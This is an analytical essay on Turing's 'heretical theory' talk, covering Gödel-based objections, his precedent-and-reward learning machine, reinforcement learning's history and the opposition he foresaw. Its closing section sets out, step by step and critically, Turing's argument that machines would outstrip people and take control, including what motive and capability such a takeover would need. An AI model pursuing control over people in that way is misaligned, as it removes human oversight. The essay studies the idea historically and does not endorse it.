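Paul Benacerraf, another American philosopher, pointed out in 1967 that Lucas cannot find a machine's Gödel formula unless he understands how the machine works. If the human mind follows a formal system, that system may be far too complicated for anyone to understand. On this view, Lucas has shown only that either no formal system captures everything people can do in arithmetic, or people cannot understand the one that does. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help him. Turing had already touched on this problem in 1949, when he told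 Polanyi that it would be impossible to discover the program inside even quite a simple machine, and that we are in the same position with the brain.

Gödel did not think that his theorem settled the matter either. In a 1951 lecture, he concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas believes that Gödel privately rejected the second possibility. But the theorem does not rule out such problems, and if mathematicians make no errors, Turing's view of the mind implies that such problems exist.

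### Penrose and the correction of mistakes

The physicist Roger Penrose revived Lucas's argument in two books, published in 1989 and 1994. In the later one, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he supposes that a formal system F captures all of his reasoning. He knows that his reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So F is sound, and it remains sound if he adds the assumption that he is F. He can then see that the Gödel formula of the enlarged system is true. But he is now equivalent to that system, which cannot prove its own Gödel formula. Penrose concludes from this contradiction that no formal system captures his reasoning.

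The argument depends on people knowing that their reasoning is sound, which the philosopher David Chalmers considers its weakest step. Penrose accepts that mathematicians make mistakes, but thinks these do not matter because mathematicians can correct them. He counts only the statements that they regard as "unassailably" true. The computer scientist Drew McDermott found this too vague and gave as a counterexample Alfred Kempe's proof, published in 1879, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found the error.

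Kempe's proof also illustrates Turing's point that the ability to find new methods brings a risk of mistakes. The proof was wrong, but Heawood used its main idea to prove that five colours are always enough, and mathematicians used it again to prove the four-colour theorem. A mathematician who refused to publish anything that might contain a mistake would probably not have discovered that idea.

Penrose can still say that what mathematicians accept in the long run, after all the corrections, is sound. Nobody can check this, because we do not know which of our present beliefs will survive. Copeland also worries that the objection proves too much. In 1938 Turing defined imaginary machines that can consult an "oracle", a device that answers questions no ordinary machine can answer, and showed that these machines have the same kind of limit. If the objection rules out ordinary machines as models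 of the mind, it rules out these too, along with a very broad range of others. Penrose acknowledges that the argument applies far beyond computers. Copeland says it is unclear what scientific account of the mind would be left.

### Output worth attention

After defending machines against this objection, Turing claims that people can build machines that will simulate the behaviour of the human mind very closely. He expects that these machines will make mistakes, that they may sometimes say new and very interesting things, and that on the whole their output will deserve attention "to the same sort of extent as the output of a human mind".

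Turing admits that he cannot state this exactly, and he gives an example of an obvious attempt that fails. If an intelligent machine is defined as one that will sooner or later make any given true statement, then a machine that prints every possible statement also qualifies. Such a machine would be easy to build. It needs only the first half of the proof-searching machine, which writes out all the strings of symbols in order, and a simple test to discard the ungrammatical ones. Its output would include the solution to every problem that mathematicians have failed to solve.

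The machine will also print every false statement. If it prints "Fermat's last theorem is true", it will also print "Fermat's last theorem is not true", and one of the two must be false. Turing says the machine would "probably" produce true and false statements about equally often. He could have made this precise by having it print each statement next to its negation, so that exactly half of its output was true.

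The proportion does not matter much. The machine's output is not evidence, because it would have printed the same statement whether it was true or false. Someone who thought Fermat's last theorem had a 60 per cent chance of being true before reading the output should still think so afterwards. The proof-searching machine goes through the same strings, but its reports are evidence, only because it checks that a proof is valid before reporting a formula as provable.

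Turing says that the content of his claim lies in the greater frequency of true statements, but frequency alone is not enough. A machine that printed 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on for ever would never make a mistake, but its output would soon stop being worth reading. The statements must also be new and interesting, as Turing says a sentence earlier, and he has no measure for this. A machine could, like a good mathematician, be right less often than a calculator and still be much more worth listening to. Turing concludes that only the machine's actual reactions to circumstances could prove his claim, "if indeed it can be proved at all".

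## How the machine would learn: records, indexes, rewards and chance

Since only a machine's reactions could prove his claim, Turing asks what reactions would convince people. An engineer could build a machine elaborate enough to do well on any range of tests, but its mistakes would soon give it away, because it would keep repeating them and nobody could correct it by argument. A machine that learned by experience would be much more impressive. So Turing proposes starting with a comparatively simple machine and handing it to a schoolmaster, who would know nothing about its inner workings and would teach it English and games such as chess and Go.

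### The record

Turing's machine would have a memory that lists, in chronological order, everything said to it, everything it has said, and every move and card it has played.

Taken literally, this description omits the opponent's moves, which the machine would need to reconstruct a past position. The schoolmaster would presumably type these in, so they would count as statements. The description also omits the schoolmaster's signals of approval and disapproval, which Turing introduces later. Unless these signals go on the list too, the machine would have no record of how anything turned out.

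The Manchester computer would soon have run out of space for such a record. In the five-digit code of a teleprinter, its 165,000 binary digits would store 33,000 characters, or roughly 5,500 English words. A schoolmaster and a machine exchanging forty words a minute would fill that in a little over two hours, even if none of the store were needed for a program. Games take up less space. A Go board has 361 points, so nine binary digits can identify a move, and the store would hold about seventy games of 250 moves each. The billion digits that Turing had forecast for the end of the century could record an education of more than nine years, at four hours of conversation a day.

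Turing had considered a very different use of the store in his 1950 *Mind* paper. There, a child machine would have a complete system of logic built in, and its store would consist largely of definitions and propositions. Each proposition would have a status, such as established fact, conjecture or the word of an authority. If the teacher typed "Do your homework now", the machine would store the fact that the teacher had said so. It would combine this with the established fact that everything the teacher says is true, derive a command and act on it.

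The machine in the talk stores events instead of conclusions. This takes more space, but the machine can go back to an event years later and draw a different lesson from it.

### Indexes of experiences

A long record is of little use if the machine has to read all of it before every move, so Turing adds "indexes of experiences". One might list words alphabetically with the times they had occurred, so that the machine could look up those times in its memory. Another might list patterns of stones on parts of a Go board.

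An index gives the number of a position in the machine's store, and Turing had already described the hardware that makes this kind of lookup practical. In his 1948 report he pointed out that two facts a machine needs together may be very far apart on a tape, and that the new computers avoid the problem by "dialling" any position in the store, much as a telephone exchange connects a call.

Turing's choice of patterns on *parts* of the board matters because a machine that looked up complete positions would almost never find one it had seen before. Each point is empty, black or white, so there are about 10¹⁷² ways to fill a whole board. A three-by-three block has only 19,683 possible patterns, and a board contains 289 such blocks. The machine would soon have seen most of the common patterns, and could use this experience in a game unlike any it had played.

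Copeland describes an index as an ordered list of situations, each with the action the machine took and the outcome. In Turing's own examples, the index seems to hold only times or patterns, and the machine finds the rest in its memory. The machine behaves the same way under either arrangement, but Turing's saves space because the machine can enter one event in many indexes without copying it.

At a fairly late stage of the machine's education, Turing would extend its memory to include important parts of its own configuration at each moment. He says it would then begin to remember "what its thoughts had been". It could not store all of them, since one complete copy of a computer's contents would fill a store of the same size. But if it recorded which index had decided each move, it could also index its moves by that, and might discover that it did well when it relied on patterns in the corners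 and badly when it relied on patterns in the centre.

Turing also expects new indexes to come from special features observed in the old ones. He does not explain how a machine would recognise a feature as special, which is probably the largest gap in the design. An index of words or small patterns is easy to specify in advance, but it is much harder to specify, for example, which patterns make a group of Go stones safe, though a strong player notices whether a group is safe.

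### Choosing by precedent

Whenever the machine has to choose, it looks up the features of its situation in the indexes, finds what it chose in similar situations and whether the outcome was good or bad, and chooses accordingly. Turing suggests that if the precedents conflict, the machine should at first take the action with the most precedents in its favour.

In an invented example, the machine is playing Go and can defend a group of its own stones, attack an enemy group or play in an empty corner. Three features of the position appear in its indexes. For each feature, the indexes point to past occasions when it was present, and the memory records what the machine did then and how it turned out.

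| Feature of the position | Defend | Attack | Play in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own group in danger | 4 good, 2 bad | 1 good, 2 bad | no precedent |
| Enemy group nearly surrounded | 1 good, 2 bad | 4 good, 1 bad | no precedent |
| Empty corner | 2 good, 2 bad | 1 good, 0 bad | 3 good, 1 bad |
| Total | 7 good, 6 bad | 6 good, 3 bad | 3 good, 1 bad |

Defending has seven votes in its favour, attacking six and the corner three, so the machine defends. A past position with two of the three features appears in both rows and is counted twice, which is reasonable because it resembles the present position more closely.

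The example also shows that Turing's rule is imprecise, because he says nothing about votes against a move. If the machine subtracts bad outcomes from good ones, defending scores 1, attacking 3 and the corner 2, so it attacks. If it goes by the proportion of good outcomes, defending has 54 per cent, attacking 67 and the corner 75, so it plays in the corner. The same record can therefore lead to any of the three moves, depending on the rule.

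Turing deliberately leaves this open. He expects the answer to differ from machine to machine and to change with education, until the machine has investigated the question for itself "by means of some kind of index". In the example, the machine might collect past positions in which its own group was in danger and an enemy group was nearly surrounded. If the second feature had usually been the better guide, the machine could count the votes under it three times. Defending would then have nine favourable votes and attacking fourteen, so the machine would attack.

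Turing thinks the crude rules will probably be good enough for the machine to make progress, because engineers sometimes solve problems by the crudest rule of thumb, such as asking only whether a quantity goes up or down when they change one variable. This is weak support, since an engineer who uses such a rule has usually chosen the right variable first, while the machine has to find out which features matter.

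### Where the vote goes wrong

Voting fails when the right move depends on a combination of features. Suppose the machine has two groups of stones, one on the left and one on the right. When only one is in danger, it should defend that group. When both are in danger, it can save only one by defending, so it should attack. Its record contains ten successful defences of the left group alone, ten of the right group alone, and three successful attacks when both were in danger. If both groups are in danger again, the machine finds ten votes for defending under each feature and counts the three attacks twice, once under each. Defending wins by twenty votes to six, although attacking worked all three times that both groups were in danger.

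Turing allows for new indexes, but creating one for "both groups in danger" would not be enough, because it would add only three votes for attacking, which would still lose by twenty to nine. The machine also needs a rule for choosing the closest precedents over the most numerous ones. It cannot index every combination of features, because even twenty features give 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and more than a million combinations in all.

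It is also hard to learn from a loss caused by a much earlier move. Suppose the machine blunders on the eighth of forty moves in a game and receives a bad mark when it loses. Applying the mark only to the last move would penalize the wrong one, while applying it to all forty would penalize thirty-nine sound moves as much as the blunder.

Playing more games would help, but slowly. If the machine normally wins half its games, but only 30 per cent of those in which it makes this blunder, it would win seven or eight of 25 such games on average, instead of twelve or thirteen. Luck commonly shifts such a total by two or three games, so the machine would need about 25 examples of one mistake to be fairly confident that it was a mistake.

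The schoolmaster could help by marking the eighth move immediately, but he would have to recognise the blunder himself. The machine would then be learning his opinion of the move, and it could hardly become a much better player than its teacher in this way.

A machine that counts only favourable votes can also get stuck. If it happens to defend the first time and wins, defending has one vote and every other move has none. It will then keep defending, however often this fails, because the moves it has never tried still have no votes.

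The machine Turing describes also does not look ahead. In 1948 he had suggested that intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search, but in the talk he does not mention that a player might examine the replies to a move before making it. A chess machine that relied on precedent alone would lose pieces to simple traps whenever its indexes lacked the relevant feature.

### Pleasure, pain and the schoolmaster's anger

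The design requires the machine to tell good outcomes from bad ones. Turing finds it very difficult to see how to proceed without some such idea, which he compares to the psychologists' "pleasure principle". He suggests giving the schoolmaster two keys, which represent pleasure and pain.

Turing does not claim in the talk that the machine would feel anything. In 1950 he had defined punishment and reward signals by their effects. A punishment makes the events just before it unlikely to recur, and a reward makes them more likely to. He added that these definitions do not presuppose any feelings in the machine.

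Later in its education, the machine would come to treat other conditions as desirable or undesirable because they had constantly accompanied pleasure or pain. It might, for instance, find some of the schoolmaster's expressions of anger so ominous that it could never overlook them, and he would no longer need to "apply the cane".

The indexes make this possible. Suppose the schoolmaster has typed "Careless!" twenty times and pressed the pain key after eighteen of them. The machine looks the word up, goes to those twenty places in its record and finds that pain nearly always came next. It can then treat the word itself as a bad outcome. But if it keeps counting, the word will have less effect once the schoolmaster stops using the key. After twenty more scoldings without it, pain would have followed only eighteen times in forty. To prevent this, he must press the key now and then, or the machine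 must at some point stop updating its estimate of how often pain follows the word.

Psychologists call a signal that gains its force this way a secondary reinforcer. Towards Data Science credits the computer scientist Marvin Minsky with being the first to realise, in 1954, that related methods were important for machine learning. If the usual date of the talk is right, Turing had described the effect a few years earlier, but only in a text he never published.

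Turing illustrates the idea with the schoolmaster's anger. He does not apply it to the delayed loss, but it could help there too. If a certain kind of Go position has usually led to defeat, the machine could learn to treat the position itself as undesirable. A move that led to such a position would then get a bad mark at once, thirty moves before the end of the game.

Turing had already used pleasure and pain signals in his 1948 report, which describes two kinds of randomly organised machine. He trained one kind, the P-type, with these signals, and it worked from an incomplete table. The other kind was a network of simple units, for which he proposed a pair of extra inputs at every connection so that a trainer could set each connection directly instead of using rewards.

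In Turing's small demonstration of a P-type machine, the machine soon fell into a cycle, alternating between actions B and A until a pain signal broke it. Each signal applied to all the tentative entries at once, so pain also cancelled choices unrelated to the fault. No later signal could undo what pleasure had fixed. The machine therefore assigned credit and blame crudely, and it kept no record of why an entry was there.

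The machine in the talk never has to erase anything. If a move worked ten times and then failed, the machine would keep all eleven outcomes and could reconsider them whenever it had a better index or rule. Because it looks up features, it can also use precedents in a position it has never met. The P-type treated each of its numbered situations separately, so what it learned in situation 12 did not help it in situation 13.

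On the other hand, Turing did get the P-type to work on paper, and he reports no trial of the indexes.

### The random element

Turing stops there, since further suggestions would probably amount to an analysis of how people teach children. But he also proposes that each machine have a tape bearing a random series of figures, such as 0 and 1 in equal quantities, and use it in making choices. Its experiences would then not completely determine its behaviour.

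In his 1947 lecture, Turing had already mentioned giving the ACE "some electronic roulette wheel". According to Copeland, Max Newman recalled in an interview that Turing was deeply convinced the real brain had a roulette wheel in it somewhere. A tape has a practical advantage over a roulette wheel because an experimenter can put the same tape back and run the same lessons again.

In 1950 Turing had argued that randomness helps in searching. His example was finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, either by trying 51, 52 and so on or by picking numbers at random. This example favours the systematic method, which reaches the only answer, 81, on its 31st attempt, while picking at random from the 149 candidates takes 149 attempts on average. But Turing was thinking of problems with many solutions, where a systematic search might have to get through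 an enormous block without any. He thought learning was such a problem, because a great many forms of behaviour would satisfy a teacher. He pointed out that evolution also relies on random changes.

In the talk he gives a different reason: the tape would be useful in experiments. An experimenter could control the machine's development to some extent by faking some of the figures. Turing says that if the experimenter insisted on particular choices at ten places and the machine turned out well, about one machine in 1024 "or more" would develop to as high a degree without any faking.

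Turing does not show the calculation. Each of the ten choices is between two options, and an ordinary random tape matches the experimenter's option half the time. The chance that it matches all ten is (½)¹⁰, or 1/1024.

A batch of 1024 ordinary machines will not necessarily include a match. Each machine has a 1023/1024 chance of failing to match, so the chance that *n* machines all fail is (1023/1024)ⁿ. A batch of 710 machines therefore has an almost exactly even chance of containing at least one match. With 1024 machines the chance is about 63 per cent, and it takes more than 4,700 to reach 99 per cent.

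By educating one faked machine, the experimenter therefore learns what the best of about a thousand ordinary machines might achieve, without having to teach them all.

The calculation also shows roughly how much of the success is the experimenter's own work. If he fakes ten choices, an ordinary machine could still match his by chance, though rarely. If he fakes a hundred, only about one machine in 10³⁰ would match it, and he has more or less written the machine himself.

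Turing admits that he cannot state the figure accurately, because "degree of development" is a subjective idea. He also says that the faked machine might have been lucky in its other choices. If five of those also had to be right, only one machine in 32,768 would succeed. But other sets of choices might work equally well, which is presumably why he says "or more". If four different sets of ten would do, about one machine in 256 would succeed.

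He does not mention a further difficulty. The faked machine and an ordinary one have different figures on the rest of their tapes, so their histories may differ considerably by the time they reach the fifth of the ten places, and the same figure could then select a different move. The calculation is most reliable if the ten choices come early, or if the machine's other choices make little difference.

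### Case-based reasoning and reinforcement learning

Programmers have since built machines that work from stored precedents. In case-based reasoning, a program keeps its past cases and solves a new problem by finding the most similar ones. *Supervised Machine Learning*, a textbook chapter, places the method at one extreme of machine learning because the program does very little work until somebody asks it a question. A simple version, *k* nearest neighbours, uses a fixed number of the closest cases, such as three.

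This method would solve the problem of the two endangered groups because it compares whole cases, whereas Turing's machine counts votes for each feature separately. The three closest precedents are the occasions when both groups were in danger, and the machine did well by attacking in all of them. The method ignores the twenty defences because each differs from the present position in one feature.

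Turing's machine only repeats a former choice, whereas many case-based programs adapt an old solution to the new problem. Craw and Aamodt, in *Case Based Reasoning as a Model for Cognitive Artificial Intelligence*, call this adaptation a form of analogy. Watson and Marir, in *Case-Based Reasoning*, write that the field developed in the United States in the 1980s. Turing's talk was in print by then, but the resemblance alone is not evidence that anyone borrowed from it.

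The keys have a better-documented successor in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and receives a numerical reward that reflects how well it is doing. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of the modern field, traces its history to Turing. His *Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2019) opens with the pleasure–pain system of the 1948 report, but adds that Turing did little to develop it. *Of Mice, Men, and Machines*, from the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, gives the same origin for the idea of trial-and-error learning in a computer.

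Barto describes trial-and-error learning as a combination of search and memory. The learner tries various actions in a situation and remembers which worked there. He traces the principle to the American psychologist Edward Thorndike, who wrote in 1911 that when animals are in the same situation again, they tend to repeat the responses that brought them satisfaction. By this account, the machine in the talk is a better precursor than the P-type, because its memory links the features of a situation to actions and their outcomes, and the random tape can provide the search.

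Barto also distinguishes a reward from a correction. Correcting requires knowing the right answer, whereas a critic can judge a result without knowing how to do better. Turing's schoolmaster can do both, since he can type an explanation of a better move or press a key to judge the result.

The dates do not support a researcher's claim, carried by Fast Company Middle East, that the ideas in Turing's 1948 report ultimately led to reinforcement learning. The report was not published until 1968. Barto says that in 1954 Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley simulated a neural network that learned from rewards, and Minsky described another. The talk was also unpublished in 1954.

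Barto's own work began in the late 1970s, when he joined a project to assess the physiologist Harry Klopf's hypothesis that each neuron seeks its own form of pleasure and avoids its own form of pain. If Turing influenced the early researchers, it was more likely through the *Mind* paper, which anyone could read. Muggleton (2012), in *Alan Turing and the development of Artificial Intelligence*, pairs the child machine of that paper with BOXES, a 1968 program by Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers that learned to balance a pole.

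Later researchers made more progress than Turing on the problem of delayed losses, which Minsky called the credit assignment problem in 1961. Arthur Samuel's 1959 draughts program scored each position and looked several moves ahead. It then adjusted its scoring to bring the current position's score closer to the scores of the positions it predicted would follow.

Richard Sutton, Barto's student, developed this into temporal-difference learning in the 1980s. The program keeps an estimate V of its chance of winning from each position. After a move it changes the earlier estimate by a fraction *a* of the difference:

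V(earlier) ← V(earlier) + *a* × [V(later) − V(earlier)]

Suppose a program estimates its chance of winning at 50 per cent, then makes a move and reaches a position that it rates at 20 per cent. With *a* set at 0.1, it lowers its estimate for the earlier position from 0.50 to 0.47 without waiting for the end of the game. The low estimate for the later position works much like the schoolmaster's anger, as a learned sign that pain is coming.

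The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) announced on 5 March 2025 that Barto and Sutton had won the 2024 A.M. Turing Award. In the announcement, ACM (2025) says that Turing's 1950 paper proposed an approach to machine learning based on rewards and punishments, and mentions his experiments. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, quotes the 1947 lecture, in which Turing said he wanted a machine that could learn from experience. Neither ACM nor Dean refers to the talk, although it describes in more detail than either text how such a machine might use its experience.

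BOXES, Samuel's program and AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players in 2016 and 2017, are now historical, but reinforcement learning is still in everyday use. According to ACM, ChatGPT was trained in two phases, the second of which used human feedback as the source of reward. The Decoder's *Algorithms from the 1980s power today's AI breakthroughs* credits the technique with making possible the large reasoning models of 2025, and in 2026 it remains a standard part of training the strongest language models.

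These systems learn differently from the machine in the talk. *The Child Machine vs the World Brain* (Sammut, 2013) contrasts Turing's machine, which learns step by step from a trainer or its own trials, with H. G. Wells's idea of a permanent store of all human knowledge, and finds that recent research had moved towards Wells's idea. A language model first learns from an enormous quantity of text, which is closer to Wells's idea, and is later trained with rewards, which is closer to Turing's.

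The network also keeps no chronological list of what happened in training. Each reward slightly changes millions or billions of its numbers, and afterwards nobody can look up the occasions that led it to prefer one answer to another. Turing's machine could in principle list the earlier cases behind any choice it made, except choices it left to the random tape.

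## The opposition Turing expected

Turing could offer his listeners a design but no working machine. In his last paragraph he asks them to assume "for the sake of argument" that "these machines are a genuine possibility" and to consider the consequences of building them. He expects great opposition, some of it religious and some from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs.

### What the assumption commits him to

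"These machines" are the learning machines Turing has just described. He thought they were possible but doubted that anyone could prove it. By assuming they are possible, he can go on talking to people he has not convinced, because they can agree that building the machines would have certain consequences without agreeing that anyone will ever build them.

A "genuine" possibility has to be practical as well as theoretical. The proof-searching machine at the beginning of the talk is theoretically possible but too slow to put any mathematician out of work. Turing needs machines that people could afford to build and that would answer in a reasonable time.

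Turing had claimed only that the machines' output would deserve about as much attention as a human mind's, so the assumption does not make them cleverer than people. His remarks about intellectuals struggling to keep up depend on a further claim, that the machines would probably soon overtake us. He never says in the talk that people ought to build them.

### Galileo and the word "heretical"

Turing expects many people to oppose building the machines, unless religious toleration has grown a good deal since "the days of Galileo". In 1633 the Roman Inquisition tried Galileo for defending Copernicus's theory that the earth moves around the sun. The judges found him strongly suspected of heresy, made him renounce the theory and confined him for the rest of his life. The word "heretical" appears only in the title of the talk, and this passage comes closest to explaining it.

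Turing's theory is heretical in the ordinary sense because it contradicts the church teaching that people think by means of an immortal soul. But the talk opens with a claim that nearly everyone accepts without question, which suggests a wider sense of the word, in which a heretic can also contradict what scientists take for granted.

The idea that machines could think had already met opposition, including at the National Physical Laboratory, where Turing worked in 1946. In November of that year, after newspapers reported plans for an "electronic brain", Douglas Hartree wrote to *The Times* to object to the term. Charles Darwin, Turing's employer at the laboratory, supported Hartree. According to Gonçalves, Darwin wrote that the machines would imitate only the unconscious, automatic part of the brain, and "will in no way replace thought".

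The comparison with Galileo also suggests that Turing expected the arguments against thinking machines to look futile one day. In 1950 he recalled that Galileo's opponents had quoted a verse from Joshua in which the sun stands still, and one from the Psalms in which the earth never moves. He said that their argument looks futile now, but that it made quite a different impression before people had our present knowledge.

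Turing's comparison of himself to Galileo is a fair warning against using scripture to settle a question of fact, but it is not evidence for his theory, since people with bad theories make the same comparison. Galileo also had telescope observations, whereas Turing had a design and some exercises on paper.

Turing's opponents treated him much more gently than the Inquisition treated Galileo. Geoffrey Jefferson, the most prominent of them, wrote in March 1951 to congratulate him on his election to the Royal Society, and hoped that all his valves were "glowing with satisfaction". Turing was more worried early in 1952, when he faced prosecution for homosexual acts, then a crime in Britain. He wrote to a friend that he feared people might in future use this syllogism: "Turing believes machines think. Turing lies with men. Therefore machines do not think." Rejecting his theory because of who he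 was would have been closer to a heresy trial.

### The objections Turing called emotional

In his 1948 report, Turing had listed five reasons why people assume machines cannot show intelligence, and called two of them "purely emotional". One is an unwillingness to admit that mankind can have intellectual rivals. He thought this as common among intellectual people as among others, because they have more to lose. The other is a religious belief that any attempt to build such machines is "a sort of Promethean irreverence". In Greek myth, Zeus punished Prometheus for stealing fire from the gods and giving it to mankind.

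Turing did not think these objections needed refuting. He doubted that argument would persuade anyone who felt them, though he thought producing the machines would probably have some effect. But he added that nobody could wholly ignore the objections, because the idea of intelligence is itself "emotional rather than mathematical". Later in the report he says that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Someone who cannot bear the thought of a rival might therefore refuse to call a machine intelligent even if it did everything a clever person does.

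In 1950 Turing called the religious belief the "theological objection". It holds that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to every man and woman but not to animals or machines. Turing said he could not accept any part of this but tried to answer it in theological terms.

Turing thought the objection drew its line in the wrong place, because living things differ more from lifeless ones than people do from animals. The line would also look arbitrary to members of another religion. (His example was a supposed Muslim view that women have no souls, which Islam does not teach.) His other argument was that the objection limits God's omnipotence. God could surely give an elephant a soul if He saw fit, presumably along with a better brain, and He could do the same for a machine. People who built such a machine would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents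 do by having children.

This answers the charge of irreverence well. It is weaker as an argument that machines will think, because a believer can agree that God could give a machine a soul and doubt that He would. Turing more or less admits this when he says the machine's case seems different only because we think it less likely that God would consider the circumstances suitable. For a believer, that may be the whole question. Turing then calls the discussion "mere speculation" and turns to Galileo.

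The unwillingness to admit rivals became the "heads in the sand" objection, that thinking machines would have such dreadful consequences that we should hope and believe they are impossible. Put this way, the argument is obviously bad, since dreadful things do happen. Turing thought that people seldom said it so openly but that it affected "most of us who think about it at all". He said we like to believe that we are superior to the rest of creation, and would prefer to believe that we must be, because then we could never lose our commanding position. He thought this feeling also explained why the theological objection was popular, and he again expected the feeling to be strong in intellectual people.

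Turing offered these opponents consolation instead of a refutation, and suggested they look for it in the transmigration of souls. The joke is presumably that someone who believed in this could hope to come back as a machine.

In his May 1951 broadcast, Turing said that many people were extremely opposed to the idea of a machine that thinks simply because they did not like it. He could see why, since people would feel greatly humbled if machines, or even pigs or rats, became more intelligent than they are. Speakers on the subject usually offered "a grain of comfort" by naming something no machine could ever do, such as write good English or smoke a pipe. Turing offered none because he believed that no such limits existed.

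### Opposition to building the machines

Turing was mostly right to be impatient with people who concluded that thinking machines were impossible because they would be unpleasant. But in the talk he has already assumed that the machines are possible, and he predicts opposition to building them, so it is reasonable to ask whether the results would be dreadful.

Turing's case differs from Galileo's because objections could not stop the earth from moving, while Turing's machines would exist only if people built them. An opponent could therefore accept his whole theory and still want to prevent it from being put into practice. Turing gives such an opponent a strong reason a few sentences after the comparison, when he says that we should have to expect the machines to take control.

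His religious critics had already thought of something like this. Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, wrote to *The Times* in 1949 that even materialists would feel they had to guard themselves against the possible hostility of the machines. He compared these materialists to the people in Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*, which Turing also cites at the end of the talk. Trethowan wanted to know how far the country's rulers shared Turing's opinions. Jefferson had a political worry too. According to Gonçalves, he said in his 1949 lecture that the idea of "thinking like machines" suited certain harmful political dogmas and eroded religious beliefs that had been "mainstays of social conduct". These may be poor arguments, but neither quotes scripture, and greater religious toleration would not answer them.

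### Masters, servants and gibberish

The intellectuals in the talk have a more practical worry, that machines will take their jobs. Turing had raised this worry in his 1947 lecture. He expected the ACE to do the work of about 10,000 "computers", which then meant people who calculated for a living, and large-scale hand calculation to die out. Gonçalves notes that digital computers did replace these workers, most of them women, on a massive scale.

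Turing divided the people who would work with the ACE into masters, who would plan its programs, and servants, who would feed it cards, repair it and collect the data it needed. He expected the machine to take over the work of both in time. Mechanical limbs and sense organs would replace the servants. For example, a device could read values directly from a curve, instead of "having girls read off values and punch them on cards". The masters were also liable to be replaced, because as soon as any technique becomes stereotyped, someone can write instructions that enable the computer to do it.

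Turing warned that the masters might refuse to let this happen. They would surround their work with mystery and make excuses, "couched in well chosen gibberish", whenever anyone made a dangerous suggestion. He called this reaction "a very real danger". Such resistance could well have worked, because a programmer needed an exact description of a technique to automate it, and often only the expert could give one. The expert was also best placed to say how much of his work was routine.

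Turing was one of the masters, since he was writing programs for the ACE. According to Gonçalves, Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges connected the remark about gibberish with Darwin's letter to *The Times*. Turing may have had Darwin in mind, but Darwin was not protecting a technique of his own, and the passage makes sense without any reference to him.

Keeping their methods mysterious would protect experts less against the machine in the talk, because it learns from a schoolmaster and doesn't need written steps. Experts could refuse to teach it, but one willing expert might be enough, since people can copy the contents of one machine's store into another's. The schoolmaster in the talk is "interested in the project", and if the machine turned out as Turing expected, it would replace him.

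### Would the intellectuals have plenty to do?

Turing nevertheless thinks that the intellectuals would probably be mistaken to fear for their jobs. There would be plenty to do, he says, in trying to understand what the machines were trying to say and in trying to keep one's intelligence up to their standard. (The wording differs between editions, and Copeland notes that the phrase about understanding the machines is a handwritten insertion in the typescript.)

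Turing's claim that intellectuals will keep busy sounds like the comfort he had refused to give in his May 1951 broadcast. Darwin had also promised in 1946 that the machines would increase the need for thought, presumably because someone would have to plan their work. In Turing's version, people would have to think harder just to follow what the machines were saying, so the intellectuals would become pupils, as the machine had been under the schoolmaster. In 1948 Turing had said that intellectuals had more to lose than other people because they prized their intellectual power. He now tells them that they will keep busy because they will lose their superiority.

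But nobody might be willing to pay them for this. A firm employs a mathematician because it needs results, and if a machine supplies better results more cheaply, the firm has little reason to pay the mathematician to understand them. Some of this work might still be worth paying for. If a machine proposed a new design for a bridge, the people responsible would want someone to explain and check it before they built anything. But they would need few such people, and none once they trusted the machine more than the checker.

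Turing gave a better argument about jobs in 1947, when he said the ACE would need a great number of able mathematicians. It would take on problems too large to attempt by hand, and someone would have to put them into a suitable form and work out how large the errors in the answers could be. But this argument relied on the machine being unable to do that work, and the machines in the later talk could presumably learn it.

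Economists have another argument that might help Turing. People can keep paid work alongside machines that are better at everything, as long as machines are scarce. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write ten reports or check twenty, while a person can write one or check ten. Using the machine to check twenty reports means giving up ten it could have written, while using two people means giving up only two, so it makes sense to leave the checking to people. This would not last if the owner could build another machine for less than the two people needed to live on. Turing does not discuss what his machines would cost.

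Turing's reason for thinking that intellectuals would have plenty to do also undermines that reassurance. He expected that the machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", so there would always be more to learn. But if the machines improved faster than people could learn, the gap would grow every year, and eventually someone who had studied hard would understand the machines' latest work hardly better than someone who had not studied at all.

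Professional chess players are the nearest thing to Turing's busy intellectuals. Computers now play far better than any human, and the best players spend much of their time trying to understand the computers' moves. They still earn a living because people enjoy watching other people play, but an engineer whose employer only wants the right answer cannot rely on that.

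## From learning machines to machine control

Turing thought intellectuals would stay busy because the machines would soon be cleverer than they were. Two sentences later, he ends the talk by saying he expects the machines to take control. He uses the word "therefore" in that last sentence, so he meant some of what came before as a reason for this prediction.

### The argument step by step

Turing did not number his claims. In order, they are:

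1. People can build machines that learn and think, and they start to do so.
2. Once machine thinking has started, it will probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers".
3. The machines will not die.
4. The machines will be able to converse with each other and so sharpen their wits.
5. Therefore, at some stage, we should have to expect the machines to take control, in the way that Samuel Butler mentions in *Erewhon*.

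Turing hedges some of these claims more than others. He assumes only for the sake of argument that the machines are possible, and he calls it probable that they would overtake us. He does not qualify his claims about death and conversation. He concludes only that we should have to expect the machines to take control, which is weaker than saying that they will.

The connection between these claims is less clear. Turing mentions death and conversation after he has said that machines would outstrip us, so he may be explaining why they would, or he may be adding advantages they would have once they were ahead. For example, machines that never died would not need to be replaced as rulers. The first reading seems more natural to me, because conversation that sharpens the machines' wits would make them cleverer. Either way, a reader has to add a good deal before the conclusion follows.

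| What Turing states | What a reader has to add |
|---|---|
| Thinking machines are possible (an assumption) | People build them despite the opposition, and keep them running |
| Machine thinking soon outstrips ours | It does so in the abilities that matter for running things, as well as in games and mathematics |
| The machines do not die | People repair and copy them, and do not erase them |
| The machines converse | They learn something from each other that they did not already know |
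| We should expect them to take control | The machines have a motive, or people have a reason to hand control over. The machines can act on the world, and nobody stops them |

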